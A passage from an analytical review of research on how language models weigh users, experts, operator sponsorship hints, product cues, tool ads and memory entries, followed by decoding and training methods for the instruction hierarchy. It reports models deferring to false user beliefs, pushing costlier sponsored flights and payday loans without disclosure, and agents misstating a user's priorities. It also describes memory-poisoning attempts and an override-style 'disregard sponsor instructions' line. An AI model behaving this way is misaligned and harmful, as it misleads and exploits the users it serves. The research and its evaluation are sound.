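The scores with the claim alone also need a baseline. The report rates 415 of the 770 claims as high confidence, so a model that always answered "high" would score 53.9%. Mistral-7B's 52.9% with a neutral user is therefore little evidence that it knows climate science, though its fall to 4.3% still shows that the user changed its answers. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% with the claim alone, whether the user was neutral or appealed to authority. Koneru and colleagues note that it was insensitive to such pressure, but it may have answered "high" nearly every time.

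Models reacted differently to the other stances. With the claim alone, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 3.5 points when the user appealed to authority, but fell from 31.8% to 14.7% when the user questioned the rating. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Under an appeal to authority with no evidence, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B both scored zero, well below the 270M Gemma-3 model. Under the same appeal, Qwen2.5-32B scored 36% with no evidence and 66.5% with all of it.

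The wording of the researchers' challenges makes it hard to tell whether the model was persuaded or was just following an instruction. All three ended with "Please rate it accordingly", and a model trained to follow users might comply without treating the user's claim as evidence. Repeating the test without that sentence would separate the two effects.

### The user against a credible source in frontier models

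Koneru and colleagues' results come from small models and a single exchange about one subject. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) for sycophancy, which here means deferring to a user's false belief. They took exam questions that the models answered correctly, added one sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made the claim.

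Claims from a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, changed the models' answers far more often than the user's belief did. The user had somewhat more influence than an unnamed third party, such as a friend. An answer from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and for most models the user's claim about what the tool had returned was nearly as persuasive.

Shapira and colleagues then tested conflicts between the user and another source. In one version, a university professor supported one wrong answer and the user supported another. The researchers swapped the answers and varied the order of the statements. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

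The desire to please the user doesn't seem to explain the user's influence. The models followed the user's false belief about as often when they were told that only a private grader would see the answer. Separate checks showed that they understood who the audience was.

A model that resists the user's suggestions may also resist good evidence. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct and the model's initial answer was wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of those from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%, respectively. System messages that warned against deferring to the user also made models less likely to accept a credible source's answer.

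In experiments on two small open models, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to deference to users, and set them to zero. The models then yielded to users less often, but they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when these were right. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. A user's opinion and an expert's claim therefore seem to affect the answer partly through the same mechanism.

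The sources in these tests supplied a one-sentence verdict with no supporting evidence, so the results don't show whether a frontier model would stick to a full climate report if the user disputed it. Finding out would require repeating Koneru and colleagues' experiment with current models.

A user's claim can also make a model more careful if the model has a way to check it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), users asked agents to act on a record and, in some runs, claimed that it was empty. A search result counted or listed the items that depended on the record, and a single item was enough to disprove the claim. Among 27 agents, stating the claim added about 50 percentage points to the gap between how often they acted when it was true and how often they acted when it was false. When the claim was false, stating it roughly tripled the share of runs in which the agent opened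 the dependent items.

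## How far does a recommendation hint move the answer?

A recommendation hint often contains only the operator's wish to sell a product, whereas the sources in the last section contained claims that could be true or false. Even so, a mild hint in the system message can make a model recommend a flight that costs about twice as much as a similar one, and many models do so around half the time or more. When the user asks for the cheapest flight, models almost never recommend the sponsored one. Hints also reach models through product listings, tool output and stored memories, but the evidence on those is less complete.

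### A sponsored flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of assistant on a flight-booking website. The system message named three sponsoring airlines, drawn at random for each trial, and used one of three wordings, such as "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". The user message contained a request to fly to Mumbai, a line about the customer, and two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699.

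None of the wordings ordered the model to recommend a sponsor. The researchers wanted to see what a model does when it has room to choose, so a model that recommended the cheaper flight wasn't disobeying. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. These are the averages for five of the newer models:

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
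| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers about 29% of the time, averaged across runs with and without extended thinking. It never did so with extended thinking, so the rate without it must have been close to 60%.

The three wordings made no significant difference, but all were about equally soft, so the experiment doesn't show what a stronger instruction like "always recommend" would do.

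Maier and colleagues repeated the test with the same prompts on ten open models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The share of trials in which the sponsored flight won ranged from 17% with Phi-4-mini to 81% with Qwen3.5-9B. The average was 46.9% for the open models and 53.0% for the two OpenAI models. These rates depend on which model judges the replies, so the result supports only a rough estimate of around half.

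### The customer's wealth and the site's commission

Wu and colleagues described some customers as having jobs such as neurosurgeon or consulting partner, and others as having jobs such as warehouse or fast-food worker. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to the first group 64.1% of the time and to the second 48.6%. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. For Gemini 3 Pro, Wu and colleagues report 74% for the well-off customers but give two different figures for the others, 27% and 0%. The 0% figure is consistent with the model's overall average of 37%.

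The groups differed in their reasons for travelling as well as their wealth. The well-off customers were mostly travelling for a holiday, a concert or a visit to friends, while the others had a problem with their landlord or a relative who needed care. A model might recommend the cheaper flight because the trip sounds like an unwelcome expense, whatever the customer earns.

Reasoning before answering seemed to widen the gap between well-off customers and the others. It raised the sponsored rate by 17.5 points for well-off customers and lowered it by 9.0 points for the others, though the second change could be due to chance.

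A follow-up test put exact figures in the prompt. The researchers stated how much money the customer had and what commission the site would earn (1%, 10% or 20%), then fitted this model to the recommendations:

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_{\text{other}} - c_{\text{sponsored}}}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_{\text{sponsored}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, $c$ is a flight's price, $w$ is the customer's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. The first fraction is the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth. An extra $750 is 15% of $5,000 but less than 0.4% of $200,000. The last term is the site's commission in dollars. A large $\beta$ means the model responds to the customer's loss, and a large $\gamma$ means it responds to the company's gain.

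Most models responded more strongly and consistently to the customer's wealth than to the commission. With the two terms rescaled to be comparable, Gemini 3 Pro had a $\beta$ of 2.57 for wealth and a $\gamma$ of 0.01 for the commission. GPT-5.1 with reasoning had a $\beta$ of 0.81 and a $\gamma$ of 0.35.

Maier and colleagues ran a similar grid on GPT-3.5-turbo, with 100 trials per cell. The table shows how often it recommended the sponsored flight.

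| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The commission made almost no difference. The customer's wealth made a difference of nearly 80 points, but most of that came between $500 and $5,000, and a customer with $500 couldn't afford the sponsored flight. Among customers who could afford it, the richest were about 20 points more likely to have it recommended than those with $5,000.

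The replication is less exact than Maier and colleagues suggest. They call their fitted $\alpha$ of 0.81 close to the original 0.86, but the original seems to be a probability (86%), while theirs is in log-odds and corresponds to about 69%. The pattern of strong wealth effects and weak commission effects is better evidence that the result replicates.

When the customer had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models Wu and colleagues tested still recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did so 82.3% of the time.

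### Promotions the user didn't ask for

In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored flight every time, and GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time. The models' influence came from what they emphasised and left out, and Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsor, it described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one about 95% of the time, even though the sponsored flight cost far more.

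Most models also failed to disclose that the alternative was sponsored. GPT-5.1 omitted this 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, even though Claude almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably. But these figures depend heavily on which model judges the replies. When Maier and colleagues had two judges label the same 1,000 replies from open models, GPT-4o found undisclosed sponsorship in 33% and gpt-oss-120b in 5%.

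A third experiment told models to promote certain companies "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". In one version, the user asked for help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model attempted the problem, so the user had little need for a sponsor. GPT-5.1 never mentioned one, while Claude 4.5 Opus did in 25% of replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%.

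In the other version, the user was short of money for needs such as rent or insulin, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of replies. The other nine models tested, including GPT-5.1, did so in at least 60%. GPT-5.1 ignored the harmless hint and followed the harmful one, while Claude did roughly the opposite, so a test with one kind of product does not reliably predict what a model will do with another.

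Maier and colleagues report even higher rates for payday lenders, at 95.8% across their ten open models and 200 out of 200 for the two OpenAI models. But they measured this by counting keywords, including general phrases such as "payday loan". A reply that warned the user to avoid such loans would count as a promotion, so the true rate could be lower.

### A short request from the user

Maier and colleagues then kept the sponsorship hint and added one sentence to the user's message, after the list of flights. They tried four versions of this sentence, none longer than 30 tokens. The table lists a paraphrase of each and how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

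| Added to the user's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request in *Just Ask for a Table* asked for a table and told the model to pick the cheapest flight. Without the table, that instruction cut the rate for open models to 2.4%. Nobody tested a table without the instruction, so the table may add very little. A user who wants the cheapest option can probably ask for it without requesting a table.

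The request to act as an independent adviser had the weakest effect. With it, gemma-4-E4B's rate was 46%, compared with 45% with no request, and granite-4.0-micro's was 41%, compared with 48%. The request changes the model's role but gives it no rule for choosing between two flights, so a model can adopt the role and still favor the sponsor.

The successful requests came later than the hint, appeared in the user message, and gave a criterion that only one of the two flights met. Because these differences occurred together, the experiment can't establish that a later instruction beats an earlier one, or that users outrank operators in practice. The hint was also mildly worded. Companies intend operators to outrank users, but an operator who writes "try to guide customers" leaves the model free to answer a direct question, so following the user here doesn't violate that order.

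Maier and colleagues compare the user's request with an instruction from the operator. Adding a line to the system message that told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's best interests cut its sponsored rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table and the cheapest flight cut it to zero. They conclude that a user can outdo an operator who rewrites the whole system message. But the operator's line was vague, and they didn't test one as specific as the user's request, such as "pick the cheapest acceptable flight".

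Vague instructions to serve the customer can even backfire. In Wu and colleagues' version of this test, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsor more often when told to act only for the customer, and the rate often exceeded 90%. The researchers don't explain why.

A researcher could separate the causes by keeping the sentence "pick the cheapest acceptable flight" fixed and moving it between the system message, the start of the user message and the end. Repeating this with a firm hint would show whether the user's advantage depends on the operator's hint being mild. This matters for Harbour Travel because its customer asks for the cheapest flight, but its system message says "Recommend Corvane Air to customers" without the softer "try to". The results make Tessel the likelier answer, but they come from a weaker hint than Harbour Travel's.

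### Hints in product descriptions

A seller usually can't write the system message, but it can write its own product description, which then reaches the model as a document. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what one favourable sentence is worth. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added the sentence to one of them. Then they raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product at a price premium of $g$, then

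$$\text{price-equivalent} = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}$$

which is the smallest premium that cancels the sentence's advantage. Each product appeared first and second equally often, and each carried the sentence equally often. These are some results for GPT-4o choosing headphones:

| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
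| A neutral sentence | About 100% | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

The low-stock claim only breaks ties, since the model drops that product once it costs about 2% more, while the sales claim is worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. Yet in a test at equal prices, the first three sentences would appear almost equally powerful. Oddly, the positive version in the last row had the largest price-equivalent of all, although both sentences in that row contain the same information.

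Expert recommendations worked only when the expertise was relevant to the product. "Recommended by audio experts" had an effect of 19.8% for headphones but 1.9% for a coffee machine. Changing the wording to suit coffee machines raised the effect to 21.6%.

When nothing else separated the products, being listed first also had an effect, equivalent to a price difference of at most 3.2% on highly price-sensitive models and 14.0% on GPT-4o mini. The figure was more than 80% on Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, but these models hardly react to price, so even a weak preference has a large price-equivalent. The same problem affects any comparison between models on this scale. For example, Claude Sonnet's price-equivalent for the expert claim was only 1.6%, although it usually chose the recommended product when the prices were equal.

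Tests on GPT-4o allow a rough comparison between a seller's hint and an operator's. The seller's sentences offset a price premium of at most about 22% on headphones. In Maier and colleagues' test, GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight 45% of the time, even though it cost more than twice as much. An operator's request therefore seems to offset a price premium several times larger than a seller's best sentence does. The products and prompts differed, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between the tests, so only the direction of the difference is reliable.

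These experiments used pairs of products and fairly old models. *A Cue's Hidden Price* also covers just six pairs in each of two categories, and the researchers trust the rankings more than the exact percentages.

### Hints in the layout of a shop

Shopping agents increasingly browse websites themselves, and a website can favour a product without changing its description. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces in which one product best met each user's request. They ran every task twice with the same products and prices, once in a neutral shop and once in a shop that used eight common sales techniques to favour randomly chosen products other than the best one. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% of the time in the shops that used these techniques.

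The researchers also switched the techniques on one at a time in a general store. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Sol at its low reasoning setting:

| Techniques in use | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored placement only | 63.3% |
| Ranking that favours certain products | 75.0% |
| Part of the cost shown late | 83.3% |
| All eight | 51.7% |

The other five techniques, which included discounts, scarcity claims and trust badges, each lowered the rate of buying the best product by 10 points or less. More reasoning helped a great deal. At the high reasoning setting, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product 90.0% of the time with all eight techniques in use.

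Li and colleagues tested whether prominent placement works only because agents never see the better products further down. They moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agent opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, the agent opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48. The slot therefore changed how the agent judged the product as well as whether the agent noticed it.

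In a larger store, with 2,112 products on 88 pages, failure to search was the bigger problem. GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning bought the best product in 90% of runs when the store was neutral and in none of 50 runs when it was not neutral. In all 50 of those runs, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product.

The order of preferences in the user's request had a similar effect. Some users wanted a laptop that was light and had a long battery life, with no priority between the two. GPT-5.6-Sol usually bought the laptop that was best, among those it had inspected, on whichever preference the request mentioned first. It did so in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. In explaining its choice, it often wrongly said that the user had prioritised the first preference.

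An explicit tag can work differently from a good position. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that, in experiments by Allouah and colleagues, shopping agents responded differently to "sponsored" labels than to platform endorsements. It also describes work by Wadi and Ma, who studied sponsorship bias by varying whom the agent acts for. This is useful because the assistant in Wu and colleagues' flight experiments always worked for the booking site, and an agent that works for the buyer might discount the same hint.

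### Advertising through tools and memory

Some tools now return ads along with their results. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 search for ads on public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to call outside tools. Of the 101,363 servers that responded, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of these returned ads during the test. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't examine servers that require a login.

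Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads in the sample had an explicit "sponsored" label. For 42.2%, the tool's output didn't name the advertiser, explain the selection, state the commercial relationship or otherwise mark the item as an ad. About 65% of the links hid their destination. A model that receives an unmarked ad has little to distinguish it from an ordinary result and no disclosure to pass on to the user.

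Most of these ads were affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission if the user buys something. An affiliate link doesn't necessarily change what the tool recommends, because the operator may attach one to every result. The researchers could identify only 197 ads, on nine servers, as sponsored items that the operator had added. On many servers the ads depended on the question and changed substantially when a user asked where to buy something instead of asking about it in general.

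Pouryousef and colleagues measured what reached the model but not how it affected the answers. Measuring that effect would require running the same request with the ads removed from the tool's output.

A hint can also outlast the conversation in which it arrives. Many assistants keep a memory of notes about the user, which the software adds to later prompts. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had used more than 50 prompts to try to plant favourable recommendations in assistants' memories. If an attempt succeeds, the company's hint later reaches the model where the user's own preferences would normally appear. Given how much a label can change a claim's influence, the hint could be stronger there than on a web page. But Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how often assistants stored the hints or how often stored hints changed an answer.

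### Do people follow the recommendation?

A biased recommendation doesn't harm a user who ignores it. In a 2026 study by Anthropic, experts chose an agent's secretly preferred option 86% of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen that option anyway, so the agent's preference caused at most 86% of the choices.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 ordinary buyers. The researchers picked e-books at random to be sponsored. People chose the sponsored books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they had a traditional sponsored place in search results. Participants could later keep their book or take a dollar instead, and those who had talked to the chatbot showed no significant sign of valuing their books less. Because the books were cheap, this result is only weak reassurance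 about flights or loans.

### What companies promise

The companies behind the main assistants mostly say that they keep advertising separate from the answer. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, collected their public statements as of May 2026:

| Product | Stated policy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Some users on the Free and Go plans may see labelled ads below the response. Ads do not influence answers. |
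| Claude | No ads or sponsored links. Advertisers do not influence responses, and Claude does not add product placements that the user didn't ask for. |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below the response, with a sentence explaining their connection to the conversation. |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads can appear above or below the overview and, in some markets, within it. |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products through the service, but advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. |
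| Meta AI | Conversations may be used to personalise ads on Meta's platforms. The company's statements do not mention paid placement in chats. |

If ChatGPT works as OpenAI describes, it uses the conversation to help select an ad but doesn't use the ad to write the answer. The prompt then contains no recommendation hint to compete with the user's question. Wu and colleagues tested a very different arrangement, so their rates shouldn't be read as estimates of what ChatGPT does with its advertisers.

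The promises also apply only to particular products, not to every service built on the same models. Anthropic's commitment about Claude conversations doesn't obviously prevent a travel company like Harbour Travel from using a Claude model and adding its own sponsors to the system message, so Harbour Travel's customers would need a promise from the company itself.

Outsiders can check the separation more easily than the lack of influence. Pouryousef and colleagues cite one audit of ChatGPT, which found that ads did appear below the response and apart from it. But an answer could still favour an advertiser in its choice of words or products. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference that the commercial intervention makes:

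$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\emptyset), u, c)$$

The first term is the probability that the system recommends product $x$ to a user with preferences $u$ in context $c$ when the intervention $\pi$ is present. The second is the same probability without the intervention. Comparing them is like comparing answers with and without a source in the prompt, except that normally only the company can switch off its advertising system and ask the question again.

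## Can designers set the balance between sources?

Designers can shift the balance considerably, though usually with drawbacks. They can rearrange the prompt, adjust the probabilities from which the model picks its words, edit its internal vectors while it runs, or retrain it. Anyone can rearrange a prompt, but the other methods require access to the model's probabilities or parameters, which companies that sell closed models rarely give.

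### Moving documents and repeating the question

Repeating text in the prompt is the easiest change to make, but the results are mixed. In the 2023 "Lost in the Middle" experiments, putting the question both before and after the documents barely changed accuracy. Adding an extra copy of a task at the end of the prompt helped mainly because the end was already a good place for it.

Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed in 2023, reorders the documents instead. The model generates the first token of its answer, and software adds up that token's attention to each document across all layers and heads. The software then sorts the documents so that those with the most attention come last, and repeats the process, typically five times. Raw attention is a poor measure of influence, but here it only has to distinguish one relevant document from many irrelevant ones.

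Each round processes the whole prompt again, so Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tried to make one round enough. They suspected that a relevant document far from the end gets too little attention because of its position. Since nearly all the documents are irrelevant, they used the attention on the low-scoring ones to estimate the effect of position and removed that effect before sorting. They tested two models on 600 questions, each with about 28,000 tokens of documents.

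| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort, corrected for position | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction added nothing for the first model, because a single sort already put the relevant document, on average, about 165th out of 166. For the second model, which strongly favours the end, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. That figure may be too high, since the researchers chose the settings using the same questions for which they reported results. Repeated sorting evidently does something besides correcting position bias, but the experiment doesn't show what.

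Both models are old, and each prompt had exactly one useful document. With real search results, rearranging the list has brought much smaller gains.

### Amplifying a document's effect

Context-aware decoding leaves the prompt alone and changes the probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for every token, with and without the document, and boost whatever the document made more likely. For an answer $a$, question $q$ and document $c$, the new probability is

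$$\tilde{p}(a) \propto \frac{p(a \mid c, q)^{1+\alpha}}{p(a \mid q)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the boost, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the document supports answer A, the model's memory favours B, and $\alpha = 1$:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the document | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability with the document | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second row squared, divided by the first | 1.8 | 0.2 |
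| After scaling to add up to one | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The method can also change the model's answer from B to A. If the document raised A's probability only from 0.1 to 0.4, the model would normally still answer B, but the formula gives A a probability of 0.8.

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on passages that gave another name in place of the correct one. LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. The method also raised accuracy from 25.8% to 50.6% on instructions that go against a habit, such as ending "Better late than" with "early".

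The formula does not depend on whether the document is true, so the probability of A rises to 0.9 even if A is false. The first of those tests rewarded models for repeating false claims, because the swapped names were wrong.

Context-aware decoding can produce wrong answers even when the document is right. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, asked Llama-3.1-8B who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, and gave it a passage that included "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Ordinary decoding answered "Rashida Jones", while context-aware decoding answered "Zooey Rice". The actor's name was already probable without the passage, so the passage hardly raised its probability, and the formula favours words that the passage makes more likely. Across six models, context-aware decoding got wrong 7.1% of the questions that ordinary sampling answered correctly with unedited passages.

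### Adaptive decoding

Several later methods vary $\alpha$. *CoCoA* (2025) points out that a fixed value overcorrects when the document and the model agree, and adjusts $\alpha$ to the model's confidence. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first predicts whether there is a conflict, and uses ordinary decoding if there isn't. Both limit needless intervention, but they favour the document when they intervene.

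Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, write this whole family of methods with a single weight $\tau$:

$$\tilde{p}(a) \propto p(a \mid q)^{1-\tau}\, p(a \mid c, q)^{\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0$ the model answers from memory, at $\tau = 1$ it decodes normally, and above 1 it exaggerates the document's effect. Context-aware decoding with $\alpha = 1$ is equivalent to $\tau = 2$. In the worked example, A overtakes B at a $\tau$ of about 0.77. Any weight above that value gives the correct answer if the document is right, as does any weight below it if the document is wrong.

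The paper's method, adaptive regime routing, favors either the document or the model's own knowledge at each token. It raises $\tau$ above 1 if the model's top choice is more probable with the document than without it, and otherwise lowers $\tau$ below 1. The size of the change depends on how much the two distributions differ. In the worked example, the top choice is more probable without the document (0.8 against 0.6), so $\tau$ falls to about 0.88 and the probability of A is 0.55 instead of 0.9.

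The researchers first found which facts each model consistently got right or wrong from memory, then added true or false documents. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for the base model Llama3-8B, with 400 questions per column. AdaCAD is another method that adapts $\alpha$.

| Decoding | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
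| Ordinary | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Context-aware | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| AdaCAD | 51.5% | 3.3% | 48.5% |
| CoCoA | 31.3% | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| Adaptive regime routing | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |

With false documents, ordinary decoding already failed more than 95% of the time, so context-aware decoding could not do much worse. Its poor scores with true documents come partly from strict marking. When asked which country has the most pyramids, the model correctly answered Sudan, but at high $\tau$ it also copied the rest of the sentence, so the answer was marked wrong. Qwen2.5-7B tended to stop early instead, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland".

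Adaptive regime routing is an improvement, but it still failed on two thirds of the false documents with one model and on more than three quarters with each of the other three. Confidence is a weak guide to truth because a fluent false document can make a model more confident, and a model can be very sure of an outdated fact. The method also cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4% on one standard set of questions with reliable passages.

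Context-aware decoding mixes the effect of the document with the effect of the instruction to use it, because removing the document also makes the instruction pointless. Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately, once by replacing the instruction with its opposite ("ignore the passage") and once by swapping in an unrelated passage. Changing the passage typically had 22 times as much effect on the probability of the model's words as changing the instruction. The instruction mattered mostly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, which fits the earlier finding that the choice between strict and soft instructions makes little difference when the document is correct.

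Their method therefore boosts the two effects separately, with twice the strength on the instruction. Averaged over six models, it raised scores by 7.2 points on passages that contradicted the model's memory and by 0.8 points on ordinary ones. Context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points on the contradicting passages but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary ones. A stricter instruction alone added 3.4 and 1.2 points on the two sets of contradicting passages, so the researchers' method does more than firm wording can. Their method takes about three times as long as normal generation, and they warn operators to check passages from sources they don't control before using it.

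### Steering the model while it runs

Decoding methods change only the final probabilities. A designer can also change the attention sum, where each position $j$ contributes its attention weight times a value vector, $\alpha_j W_V h_j$. One way is to raise the attention weights on the favoured text, but this lowers all the other weights and rules out the fastest attention software.

V-Steer, the method that Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, propose, scales the value vectors instead:

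1. Run the prompt through the model once and store the value vectors, as chat software normally does anyway.
2. For each attention head, estimate how much the system's instruction and the user's instruction each contribute to the first word of the reply.
3. Select the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more.
4. In those heads, multiply the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25, then generate the reply.

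The researchers tested V-Steer on the simple formatting conflicts in which older models had mostly ignored the system message. Compliance with the system message rose from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 10.1% to 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.2% to 83.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. The best result in any setting was 92.0%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance to just over half by adding a fixed vector, but they used a different set of conflicts. V-Steer increased the time per token by about 1%, while steering the attention weights made generation 2.4 times slower.

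These figures assume that the software can identify exactly which words conflict. Pattern matching could find them in this benchmark, but real conflicts are less regular. A simpler version strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, including the user's actual task. On a broad exam benchmark with no conflicts, this version lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 66.1% to 57.6%. With a gentler setting, the exam score was 64.2% and compliance in conflicts was still 60.6%, so a designer can choose how much ability to give up.

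V-Steer strengthens whichever text the designer marks. When Zeng and colleagues marked an intern's instruction over a CEO's, Llama-3.1-8B followed the CEO in 14.9% of replies, down from 42.1%.

### Training models to follow the hierarchy

Training changes the model for every later prompt, so nobody has to mark the conflicting words. The main difficulty is finding examples that teach the order of authority without also teaching the model to refuse reasonable requests.

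In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about how the system and user messages relate before answering. Their dataset, VerIH, has 7,192 examples, and in half of them the user contradicts the system message. For instance, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections and the user asks for no special formatting. A short program checks the reply and rewards the model for following the system message. The table shows accuracy on a separate test of conflicts.

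| Model | Reasoning only | With a reminder of the hierarchy | With the reminder and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Training helped the three smaller models a lot and hardly changed their scores on general knowledge and mathematics. The newest and largest model got nearly all of its gain from the reminder, a few sentences in the system message with instructions to think about the conflict and give the system message priority. An operator with a strong model should therefore try the reminder before paying for training.

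*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept rewriting its attacks as GPT-5-Mini improved. The paper defines the instruction hierarchy as a filter on all possible replies. For each message, from the highest rank to the lowest, the filter removes the replies that don't satisfy it. The filter skips any instruction that would leave no replies.

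If the system message requires French and the user asks for two sentences, the model should write two sentences in French. If the user asks for English, the model should still answer in French.

Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. To discourage blanket refusals, the training included harmless requests that only looked forbidden. Science and mathematics scores held up, but the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on typical chat questions fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

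Unusual examples can teach a model the instruction hierarchy well. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues found in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) that existing training sets include conflicts between rules, or between rules and tasks, but never between two whole tasks. They wrote 9,544 examples in which each message tells the model to process the other. For instance, the system message might tell the model to put the user's text inside a pair of tags, while the user tells it to swap the uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. To answer correctly, the model has to treat the user's command as text to process.

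The researchers measured performance in conflicts as a share of performance without them. On four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts, that share rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, including in cases where the inserted instruction came from a tool. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. In a few cases the trained models did better with a conflict than without one, which suggests training had made them too likely to treat ordinary requests as suspect.

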